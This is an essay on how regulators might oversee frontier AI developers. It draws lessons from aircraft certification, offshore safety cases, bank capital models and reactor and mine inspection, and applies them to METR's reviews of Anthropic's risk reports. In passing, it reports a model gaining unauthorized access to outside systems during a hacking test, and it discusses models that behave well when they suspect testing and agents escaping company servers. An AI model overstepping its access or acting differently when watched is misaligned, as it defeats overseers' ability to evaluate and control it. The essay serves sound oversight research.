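Delegated findings should expire when the system changes, a lesson from MCAS. Suppose Model X's developer has found that the model cannot attack outside computers because it has no internet access, and a product team then gives it a web browser. The finding should lapse immediately, before anyone decides whether the browser matters. A written list of triggers for expiry could include new tools, wider permissions, weaker filters, a large jump in a related test score, and any incident that contradicts the finding. The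 product team must also notify whoever made the finding, since the FAA's flight testers knew about the change to MCAS and the agency still didn't act on it.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

EASA's method estimates the chance that a company has missed a failure to comply with a rule, so it requires detailed rules. Aviation has thousands of pages of them, and an engineer with delegated authority can often compare a measurement with a written limit. Nobody has written an equivalent limit for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Most important findings about Model X would therefore remain matters of judgement, which EASA generally treats as complex. This makes every named risk in the table complex, so the criterion does not distinguish between them.

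Novelty could stop being useful in the same way. EASA's examples of novelty include new functions and the potential for new kinds of failure, and almost every frontier model has both. If every risk counted as novel each time a developer trained a model, the class would depend only on the developer's record. A more useful question would be whether the model, its tools or its tests have changed in a way that makes the last outside finding unreliable. A slightly improved chatbot might then count as familiar, but not if it had been given control over a company's servers.

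The Boeing 737 MAX took five years to certify, and its design changed relatively slowly afterwards, whereas frontier models change much faster. If a developer had to wait for an official to classify every adjustment, it would either slow down a great deal or stop reporting small ones. Automatic triggers would help, but somebody would have to decide in advance which adjustments were small enough to ignore, and that decision could be wrong, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots were.

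Aviation law also gives authorities powers over delegated staff that AI law does not. The FAA can end an engineer's authority at any time, and it can take back a company's authority to make findings, as it did with the MAX and 787 certificates. The staff who test a frontier model have no comparable status, and no public duty that clearly overrides a manager's instruction to hurry. Until the law changes that, calling their conclusions "delegated findings" would make developer-scoped testing sound more official without making it more independent.

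## Deciding how far to accept a developer's own risk assessment

Delegation lets an operator's staff settle particular safety questions under a regulator's rules. Some regulators go further and let the operator write the whole argument that its system is safe enough, which the regulator then decides whether to accept. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a *safety case*. AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments.

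### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental Petroleum, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the permit system meant to prevent such mix-ups had routinely broken down, and that managers had too readily believed it worked. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks before the explosion, but Cullen considered the official inspections too superficial to be of much use as a test of safety.

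At the time, government rules mostly prescribed specific equipment and procedures, and an operator that followed them could believe it had done enough. Cullen wanted operators to work out for themselves what could go wrong and convince a regulator that they had dealt with it. He also recommended moving oversight from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. From late 1995, no platform could operate in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

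In its safety case, the operator must do four things:

1. Identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as an explosion or a ship collision.
2. Evaluate the risk from each hazard.
3. Show that its safeguards make the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". It can refuse a further safeguard only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed.
4. Show that its management and audits will keep those safeguards working.

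The operator must also have independent specialists verify the equipment that prevents or limits a major accident.

When HSE accepts a case, it confirms that the operator's approach can control the risks if carried out as described. HSE does not certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains legally responsible. The operator must then follow the procedures in the case, review it at least every five years and seek acceptance again for major changes. The new AI laws include only part of this arrangement. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer follows its own framework, but nobody has to accept the framework first.

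The results are encouraging, although it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from safety cases. British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that, between 2004 and 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. But the European figure includes Norway, which has a somewhat different system, and many offshore deaths come from falls and dropped loads, which safety cases are not mainly meant to prevent. Britain also changed its regulator and much of its equipment at the same time as it introduced safety cases.

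HSE's inspections are a reason for caution. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE examined safety-critical equipment on nearly 100 installations and found serious weaknesses in many operators' maintenance. All of these installations needed an accepted safety case to operate, so acceptance had not ensured that the safeguards in the case still worked.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

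*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the government's independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger. The people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the work as finished although about 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open" and about 30 per cent were "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without properly checking it, and the ministry's project team approved it.

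The Nimrod safety case had an author, an outside adviser and an official who approved it, much like an offshore safety case. But HSE did not own the oil platforms and could stop them operating. The Ministry of Defence was approving its own aircraft, so nobody in the process had a strong reason to look for problems.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wants analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. A regulator can partly correct this bias by employing people to challenge the safety case, but they need enough access to find hazards its author missed, because even a well-written case can omit a hazard.

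### How banks' models set their capital

Neither example measures how far an operator's own assessment is from the truth. Economists have measured this gap in banking, because loans default often enough to compare predictions with results.

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The international minimum is 8 per cent of "risk-weighted" assets, before additions. Under the standard method, regulators publish the weights. A €1 million loan to a company without a credit rating usually has a weight of 100 per cent, so the bank needs €80,000 of capital for it.

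Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, let banks use their own models to help determine how much capital they must hold against a loan, if their supervisor approved the models. The bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default, and sometimes also how much it would lose, and a formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. A €1 million loan requires €80,000 of capital at a weight of 100 per cent, but only €32,000 at 40 per cent. The bank usually has better information about the borrower than the regulator does, but it also profits from a low estimate, because it can then lend more with the same capital.

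German banks moved their loans to the new models in stages, so Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig could compare loans under the models with loans under the standard method over the same period in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). The models underpredicted defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. A bank that expected 20 defaults in 1,000 loans, for example, would have had 25 to 30.

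The study period included the financial crisis, so bad luck might explain some of the underprediction, but it does not explain the other results. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans made under the standard method, yet had lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and priced it correctly while underreporting it to the regulator. An AI developer's superior knowledge of its model is therefore not enough reason to trust what it reports.

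*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), by Matthew Plosser and João Santos, compares banks' own risk estimates for large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank was assessing the same borrower, so differences between their estimates could not be due to different borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A 2014 version of the paper reports gaps in the estimated probability of default of up to 1 percentage point across a bank's portfolio, enough to improve its main capital ratio by as much as 33 per cent.

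Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng examined trading instead of lending in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). Banks report a daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. The researchers counted how often large banks in North America and Europe lost more than that. When a bank's capital fell, it had substantially more such days in the following quarter, especially when the financial system was under stress.

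Regulators penalize a bank whose losses exceed its estimate too often. They set the capital requirement by multiplying the reported risk by at least 3, and the multiplier rises in steps from the fifth such breach in a year to a maximum of 4 at the tenth. This penalty comes later and is capped, while a low estimate reduces the capital requirement immediately. The researchers used a step in these rules where the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly to help separate the effect of the incentive from bad luck.

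The findings of all three studies can be explained without anyone having lied. A modeller can choose among several defensible methods, and a bank short of capital has a reason to prefer the one that gives the lowest risk estimate. A developer approaching a launch or share sale has a similar incentive. Its bias would be harder to detect, because AI catastrophes are too rare to check its estimates against. But regulators could use Plosser and Santos's method and have several groups assess the same model separately. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute did this, not quite intentionally, when they tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its task.

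### The output floor

In 2017, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international banking standards, limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with both its own models and the standard method, and the figure it uses must be at least 72.5 per cent of the standard one. The table shows a bank with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard method and €50 billion under its own models.

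| | No floor | 55% floor | 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure allowed | None | €55 billion | €72.5 billion |
| Figure the bank uses | €50 billion | €55 billion | €72.5 billion |
| Capital at 8% | €4 billion | €4.4 billion | €5.8 billion |

The full floor raises this bank's capital requirement by €1.8 billion. A bank whose models gave €80 billion would use that figure, and the floor would not affect it.

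The European Union is phasing the floor in, from 50 per cent in 2025 (55 per cent in 2026) to 72.5 per cent in 2030, with temporary concessions for some mortgages and company loans. The United States has had a stricter rule, the Collins Amendment, since 2010. It requires large banks that use models to also meet the minimum capital ratios under the standard method, so in effect the floor is 100 per cent. In 2023 American regulators proposed to stop letting banks use their own models for credit risk, but they did not adopt that version.

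Once a floor applies, the bank gains nothing from making its model more accurate. The standard weights can also be crude. If two unrated companies have the same weight, a bank may prefer to lend to the riskier one because it pays more interest. The Basel Committee accepted some of this crudeness to limit the damage from a bad model, even if nobody could prove the model was bad.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

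Anthropic now publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases. The misalignment section of its August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims, some with supporting arguments. One claim is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and another is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Outsiders will find the second claim hard to check, for the same reason that inspectors struggled to establish whether Iraq's nuclear declaration was complete.

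Anthropic decides what counts as an adequate argument. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the current version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, relies on Anthropic making a "strong argument", and the company can change the policy's contents at any time. The August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. METR has reviewed parts of these reports since 2025, but unlike HSE, it cannot stop an operation whose case it rejects.

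In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR assessed Anthropic's whole report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other private material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It thought several supporting claims were weak, and its main doubt was whether Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment in a model that might recognize them as tests. METR expected the public report to reflect a revised draft that Anthropic had shared on 3 March.

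METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then about an incident in January, before the release, when an early version of the model gained unauthorized access to an outside party's real systems during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff identified the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

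The January incident does not contradict METR's remark, which concerned public use, and one intrusion in a badly configured test might not have changed the verdict. But the intrusion does make the absence of reported incidents weaker evidence than it seemed. Preparing material for an outsider also led Anthropic to find something it had missed, which is a benefit of external review even if the reviewer finds nothing.

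### The staff survey behind the February report

The May review was the most critical. It covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR saw a private supplement, summaries of some internal monitoring, the questions from a staff survey and answers to its own questions. It judged that the report did not adequately support the company's conclusion.

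Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of the company's tests for them to be informative. Anthropic asked the employees whether, with modest improvements to the surrounding software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, each would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

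Five employees initially gave a higher answer. After Anthropic sent them follow-up messages, four changed to the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although METR saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, rechecking only the alarming answers can only make the result more reassuring.

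METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, which treated the absence of full automation of AI research as enough to call the risk low. A model could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by running the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion. On Anthropic's original evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the fifth employee and one other point of wording, and it removed those two criticisms from an updated review. It still judged the evidence inadequate.

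The February report's conclusion was probably right, so a regulator interested only in the conclusion could have accepted the report. But the developer would have used the same reasoning for its next model, when it would not yet have had months of public use as evidence.

### The disputed threshold

The October review had the least evidence behind it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments without altering its conclusions. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. That agreement deserves less weight than the one in March because the reviewers had only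 the developer's own account.

For the November review, METR returned to automated research and had far better access. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, although Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

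Anthropic had set its threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. Its August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic's statement was literally true, but the margin was too narrow to give much confidence that the models were below the threshold.

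The measurements were too uncertain to settle the matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one unusually large training run explains part of the rise, and that without it the figure is about 1.4. METR had other evidence for a figure near 2, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot easily decide between METR's estimate and Ord's.

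Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies accelerate too. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged in a filing for its planned share sale that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had planned to strengthen its security and internal monitoring by that point, but in the filing it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

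METR's reviewers found real faults, and Anthropic let them publish their criticisms. But Anthropic had written the threshold, measured its own models against it and kept the decision about what to do next. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that anyone can yet audit such assessments properly. She argues that companies do not make standardized claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. If she is right, even an excellent reviewer's agreement gives less assurance than an HSE acceptance.

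### What a floor would look like for AI

A bank regulator does not have to prove that a model is wrong before requiring more capital. An AI regulator could similarly set minimum safeguards that no internal assessment can remove. The incidents of the past two years suggest some candidates:

- Filters against help with biological weapons run on every use of a capable model, including use by staff and contractors.
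- Before a hacking test with safeguards switched off, someone outside the test team confirms that the model cannot reach the internet.
- Once a model may have crossed a danger threshold, a fixed level of protection against theft applies.

For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published its February risk report during that time. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research but not the two on biological and chemical weapons, and reading those sections might not have revealed the lapse. A rule that filters must always run would have helped only if somebody had checked the system itself.

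A second kind of floor, more like the Basel one, would limit how far a developer's argument could reduce the safeguards. Suppose a public body sets a standard level of protection, from 1 to 4, for each risk, using facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether an AI agent can change code on the company's servers. The developer may argue for a level at most one step lower. The next table applies this rule to four of Model X's risks, with invented levels.

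| Risk from Model X | Standard level | Developer's proposal | Lowest level allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Agents exceeding their authority inside the company | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Theft of the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mass manipulation | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the reviewer finds its argument convincing, the developer gets what it asked for on two risks. On the other two, the argument would save it only one step, however strong it was. This limit would sometimes be unfair to a developer whose argument was correct, but the bank studies suggest that low estimates are most common among firms with the most to gain from them, and a reviewer often cannot tell whether a low estimate is accurate.

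The Basel floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, so a bank can offset a low risk estimate for some assets with a high one for others. An AI floor should apply to each risk separately, since excellent filters against biological misuse do nothing to contain an agent that has escaped onto the company's servers.

The rule should also cover unclear evidence. A regulator could treat a threshold as crossed whenever the plausible range includes it. With a threshold of 2 and a range of 1.5 to 2.8, the stronger safeguards would apply at once, even if Anthropic and METR still disagreed about the true figure. Some safeguards would start too early, but the developer would have a reason to produce better measurements, whereas at present it can benefit from the doubt.

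Minimum safeguards can burden people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's Dario Amodei concedes in a reply that thezvi reproduces that the company's biological filters block a significant number of harmless requests, and that competitors advertise looser ones. Holding all developers to the same minimum would remove that competitive advantage, but it would also leave legitimate biologists without an alternative. The regulator could exempt vetted laboratories, as long as developers could not exempt themselves.

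Developers might also treat the minimum safeguards as all that safety requires, as some oil companies did with the detailed rules that existed before Piper Alpha. Cullen's answer was to make the operator argue for its own safeguards, and AI developers would still need to do this even if minimum safeguards were set. A developer would have to explain which dangers remained with those safeguards in place and persuade a reviewer who had the power to refuse approval.

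## Deciding how much to inspect

A reviewer who can refuse a developer's safety case must still decide how much of the evidence to check. Checking everything takes a long time, and a reviewer with a small budget may check very little. Some legislators and regulators have therefore set the amount by rule. American mine inspectors must cover every mine, European authorities must test a minimum number of vehicles, and American reactor inspectors check a planned sample and add to it when they find problems.

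### Every mine, several times a year

The US mine safety statute, reprinted in govinfo's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, requires inspectors to examine the whole of each underground mine at least four times a year and each surface mine at least twice, even if a mine has a good safety record. Inspectors come without advance notice.

Mines that release a lot of methane, which can explode, get extra inspections. A mine that releases more than 1 million cubic feet of gas in 24 hours must have a spot inspection at least every five working days. The interval is ten working days above 500,000 cubic feet and fifteen above 200,000. Because the law ties these inspections to a measured quantity of gas, the operator and the inspectors have little to argue about. The five-day rule also applies for five years after a gas explosion or ignition that killed or seriously injured someone.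 Miners can demand an immediate inspection if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or an imminent danger.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which carries out the inspections, reported completing 100 per cent of them in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and 99.71 per cent in 2021. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) estimated that the agency had failed to complete 1,589 inspections between fiscal years 2018 and 2021. In 982 cases, an inspector found the mine not operating, and the agency removed the inspection from its list. The agency argued that an attempted inspection could replace a real one, but the auditors disagreed because nobody had inspected the whole mine. The agency had also created its own categories of mines and exempted some from inspection, although the statute mentions no exemptions.

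The auditors analysed 78,598 inspections, so the shortfall was about 2 per cent, although this excludes more than 9,000 mines whose status had changed, which the auditors could not test. The quota mostly worked, but the agency decided what counted as an inspection and reported its own results, and it had not fixed similar problems that auditors found in 2011. A law requiring a fixed number of outside tests of an AI model would have to specify whether to count unfinished tests, such as the one that the UK's AI Security Institute could not complete on Astra. Someone other than the evaluator should probably count the tests.

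### A minimum number of vehicles

The European Union tightened its vehicle checks after the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers had installed software that reduced a car's emissions during official tests. According to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*, each country must now check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country that registers 2 million vehicles must test 50, and one that registers 100,000 must test five.

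The law fixes the number of tests but lets the authority choose the vehicles. The authority must consider the risks, well-founded complaints and test results from recognized third parties. It can check documents and, where appropriate, test vehicles in a laboratory or on the road.

Fifty tests for 2 million vehicles can be useful because cars of the same type share a design, so a test of one car can reveal a fault in hundreds of thousands. Copies of an AI model are alike in the same way, as long as they have the same tools, filters and permissions. But tying the number of tests to sales would work badly for AI, because a model used only by the developer's staff has no sales and would need no tests under that rule.

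### A planned sample at every reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its current inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, since April 2000. It replaced a system that critics considered inconsistent and subjective. Every plant receives "baseline" inspections of subjects such as safety equipment, emergency planning and protection against sabotage. For each subject, the NRC sets a range for the number of items to check. Until recently, for example, inspectors checked between 16 and 24 samples of a plant's fire protection.

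Operators also report performance indicators, including how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. The NRC grades these indicators and its own findings by colour. Green is the least serious grade, and a green finding has very low safety significance. The NRC adds inspections as results worse than green accumulate, but a good record cannot reduce inspection below the baseline.

Baseline inspection hours for nuclear reactors changed little for 25 years. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports about 2,165 hours per site each year in 2000 and 2,012 hours before the latest reforms.

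### The industry's request to inspect itself

In October 2017 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, proposed letting operators assess themselves in place of some full NRC inspections. Operators would use standard checklists and give the NRC their plan beforehand, and each team would include one person independent of the organization. NEI argued that this would save effort on both sides, build the staff's skills and respond faster to new trends. In a September 2018 letter, reported by Power Magazine, NEI pointed out that American reactors had operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years.

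The Union of Concerned Scientists and several local groups opposed the idea. Isom (2018), in *Proposed Transformational Changes to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Engineering Inspections*, reports the conclusions of an NRC working group and the main objections it received:

- NRC inspectors were better than operators at finding design problems.
- The hidden problems that they kept finding suggested that operators were not ready to take over.
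- The operator's staff would be biased both in choosing what to sample and in reviewing it.

The working group could draw on an earlier trial from the 1990s, in which the NRC reduced its own inspections in 23 cases where an operator assessed itself. The NRC had expected to need about a quarter of its usual effort, but it needed between a quarter and a half. Operators took more responsibility for problems they had found themselves, but the group found no demonstrable gain in safety.

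NRC staff had also reviewed 17 significant engineering and fire protection findings from a three-year period. The NRC had identified 11 of them, and in seven of those the operator's staff had already noticed the problem but had not recognized how serious it was. The numbers are small, but these seven cases are strong evidence against self-assessment, because the operators had misjudged the problems and looking for them more often would not have helped.

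The working group still thought self-assessment could be useful if done properly. NRC inspectors would examine a plant's engineering every year in a four-year cycle, and the operator might eventually do one of the four inspections itself, with the NRC reviewing its work. The industry would first have to write a standard and show that it worked. When NEI produced a draft, NRC staff asked how it would ensure enough depth and rigour, and how the public could see the scope.

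Critics feared that the practice would spread. A contributor to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) warned that the industry also wanted self-assessment for radiation protection, emergency preparedness and security, and argued that the NRC should not inspect less just to save money. Leading House Democrats demanded details in July 2019. The following month, the NRC's chairwoman said the proposal was no longer moving forward (Dillon, 2019, *NRC Drops Bid To Allow More Industry Self-Inspections*). The NRC confirmed the decision in an official notice, *Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement Initiative* (2019). It dropped the idea without the demonstration its working group had wanted, and the timing suggests that political pressure mattered at least as much as the evidence.

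### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC later came under pressure to inspect less. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress directed it to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. Since July 2025 inspectors have normally checked the minimum number of items in each range, rather than aiming for the average as they did before. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved much larger cuts, which Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes as the most substantial since the system began. The table shows the staff's plan for a typical site.

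| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The total falls by 38 per cent. The commissioners then made two changes, set out in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They kept a team inspection of how operators find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to drop. They also scheduled the new 175-hour engineering inspection for every three years, although the staff had proposed it for every year. Engineering inspections used to average 280 hours a year and will now average about 58. Obadina and Siwy put the retained team inspection at 35 hours a year in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection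 Procedure Changes*. If nothing else in the plan changed, the total falls by closer to 42 per cent than to the 38 per cent in the agency's public summary, NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

The NRC will also stop leading security drills, which test a plant's defences against attack. By 2028, operators will lead them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The new arrangement is fairly close to self-assessment, which the NRC dropped for engineering seven years ago.

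The case for the cuts is that reactors have become safer while the amount of inspection has barely changed. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years, and unplanned shutdowns fell by roughly half. Findings worse than green were about 70 per cent less common after 2015 than before. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver (2026) agreed with the staff that this improvement justified less oversight.

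But reactors became safer under roughly 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so their record is not evidence that they would stay as safe under 1,200. The staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many hours a plant needs. The number of findings is also a poor guide, because it depends on how much inspectors look. Green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose afterwards. The staff recognized that other things had also affected the count, and they relied more on shutdowns and accident precursors, which are better evidence.

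In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) approved most of the changes but objected to judging engineering inspections by how many serious problems they find. These inspections are meant to discover how close equipment is to failing, so most of their findings will look minor. He also warned that the cuts together meant relying more on operators to find their own faults. The NRC is also raising its threshold for publishing findings, so inspectors will now class a problem as minor if the equipment has lost some safety margin but still works. The operator must still fix the problem, but outsiders will see fewer early signs of decline.

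The NRC's commissioners can restore inspections if safety declines significantly, and the staff plan to assess the effects of the cuts by December 2028. That is a sensible precaution, but the staff list slower detection of early signs of decline as a drawback, so the NRC might learn late that it had cut too much.

AI regulators could copy the baseline, but they have much less reason to copy the cuts. The NRC had 25 years of fairly consistent data on nearly the same machines, and no frontier developer has a comparable record. The 2025 change also shows how a minimum can become the normal amount. Fire inspectors used to aim for about 20 samples, but the new range is 12 to 20, so they will now normally check 12. Anyone who sets a minimum for AI evaluations should assume that a hurried evaluator will do only the minimum.

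### How large a sample has to be

Statistics can help to set the minimum if the inspector has a list of similar items and wants to know whether any are faulty. Nuclear safeguards inspectors use this approximation:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here *N* is the number of items on the list, *d* is the number of faulty ones, *β* is the accepted chance of missing them all, and *n* is the number to inspect. The formula follows from three steps:

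1. If inspectors choose *n* of the *N* items at random, the chance that they leave out a particular faulty item is 1 − n/N.
2. The chance that they leave out all *d* faulty items is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself *d* times, or (1 − n/N)^d.
3. Setting this equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

Suppose the developer of Model X makes 200 claims about its safeguards, such as "the biological-weapons filter runs on every conversation" or "no agent can change its own permissions". If ten of the claims are false and the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten, they need to check 52. If only one claim is false, they need to check 190. The next table gives sample sizes for other cases, rounded up.

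| False claims among 200 | 20% chance of missing all | 5% chance of missing all | 1% chance of missing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 28 | 42 |
| 10 | 30 | 52 | 74 |
| 5 | 56 | 91 | 121 |
| 2 | 111 | 156 | 180 |
| 1 | 160 | 190 | 198 |

The formula slightly overstates some sample sizes (it gives 52 where an exact calculation gives 51), so inspectors who use it sometimes check slightly more than they need to. The sample size depends far more on the number of false claims than on the accepted risk. Inspectors can learn a lot about widespread carelessness from a quarter of the list, but they have to check nearly all of it to look for a single false claim.

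Nobody knows *d* beforehand, so the inspectors have to choose it based on how many false claims they could tolerate. They might tolerate a few about record-keeping, but not even one whose failure could let an agent copy itself out of the company. A sample of 52 would have a 74 per cent chance of leaving that claim out, so inspectors need to inspect every claim when looking for rare, severe faults.

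Inspectors can check every critical claim and only a sample of the rest. Suppose 40 of Model X's 200 claims are critical in this sense. If ten of the other 160 are false, checking 42 of those 160 is enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. Inspectors would check 82 claims in total, compared with 190 if they treated all 200 alike. This reduction depends on choosing the right 40, and the developer should not make that choice alone, for the same reasons that it should not set the weights on the list of risks.

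The inspectors must also choose the rest of their sample at random. The calculation no longer holds if the developer picks the 42 claims, because the developer can pick the ones it knows to be true.

### Faults that an inspection cannot reveal

The calculation assumes that an inspector who checks a false claim will recognize it as false. This is reasonable for a claim about a fire extinguisher but often wrong for a claim about an AI model. Suppose checking a false claim exposes it only half the time, independently of the other checks. With ten false claims, inspectors would need to check 104 claims to keep the chance of missing all ten at 5 per cent, twice as many as before. With one false claim, they would have a 50 per cent chance of missing it even if they checked all 200.

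Checks often don't fail independently, and larger samples then help even less. The software in the diesel scandal detected the official test, so repeating that test on another thousand cars would have produced only clean results. Authorities needed a different test, such as measuring emissions on the road.

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test poses the same problem. During Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning often mentioned the possibility that it was being tested. If such suspicion changes a model's behaviour, 10,000 more simulations of the same kind would only measure more precisely how it behaves when it suspects a test. Evaluators would probably learn more from a few hundred records of real internal use.

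A rule that sets how much inspection is required should also require more than one method for any risk that a model could conceal. To check whether agents exceed their authority inside the company, evaluators might have to run staged tests, read a random sample of real logs and attack the monitoring system. If they spent 50 days on only one of these, they would meet a 50-day quota but could miss such behavior.

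### What inspections achieve

A quota also assumes that inspections change what operators do. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson tested this in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). They compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. They detected no loss of jobs or sales.

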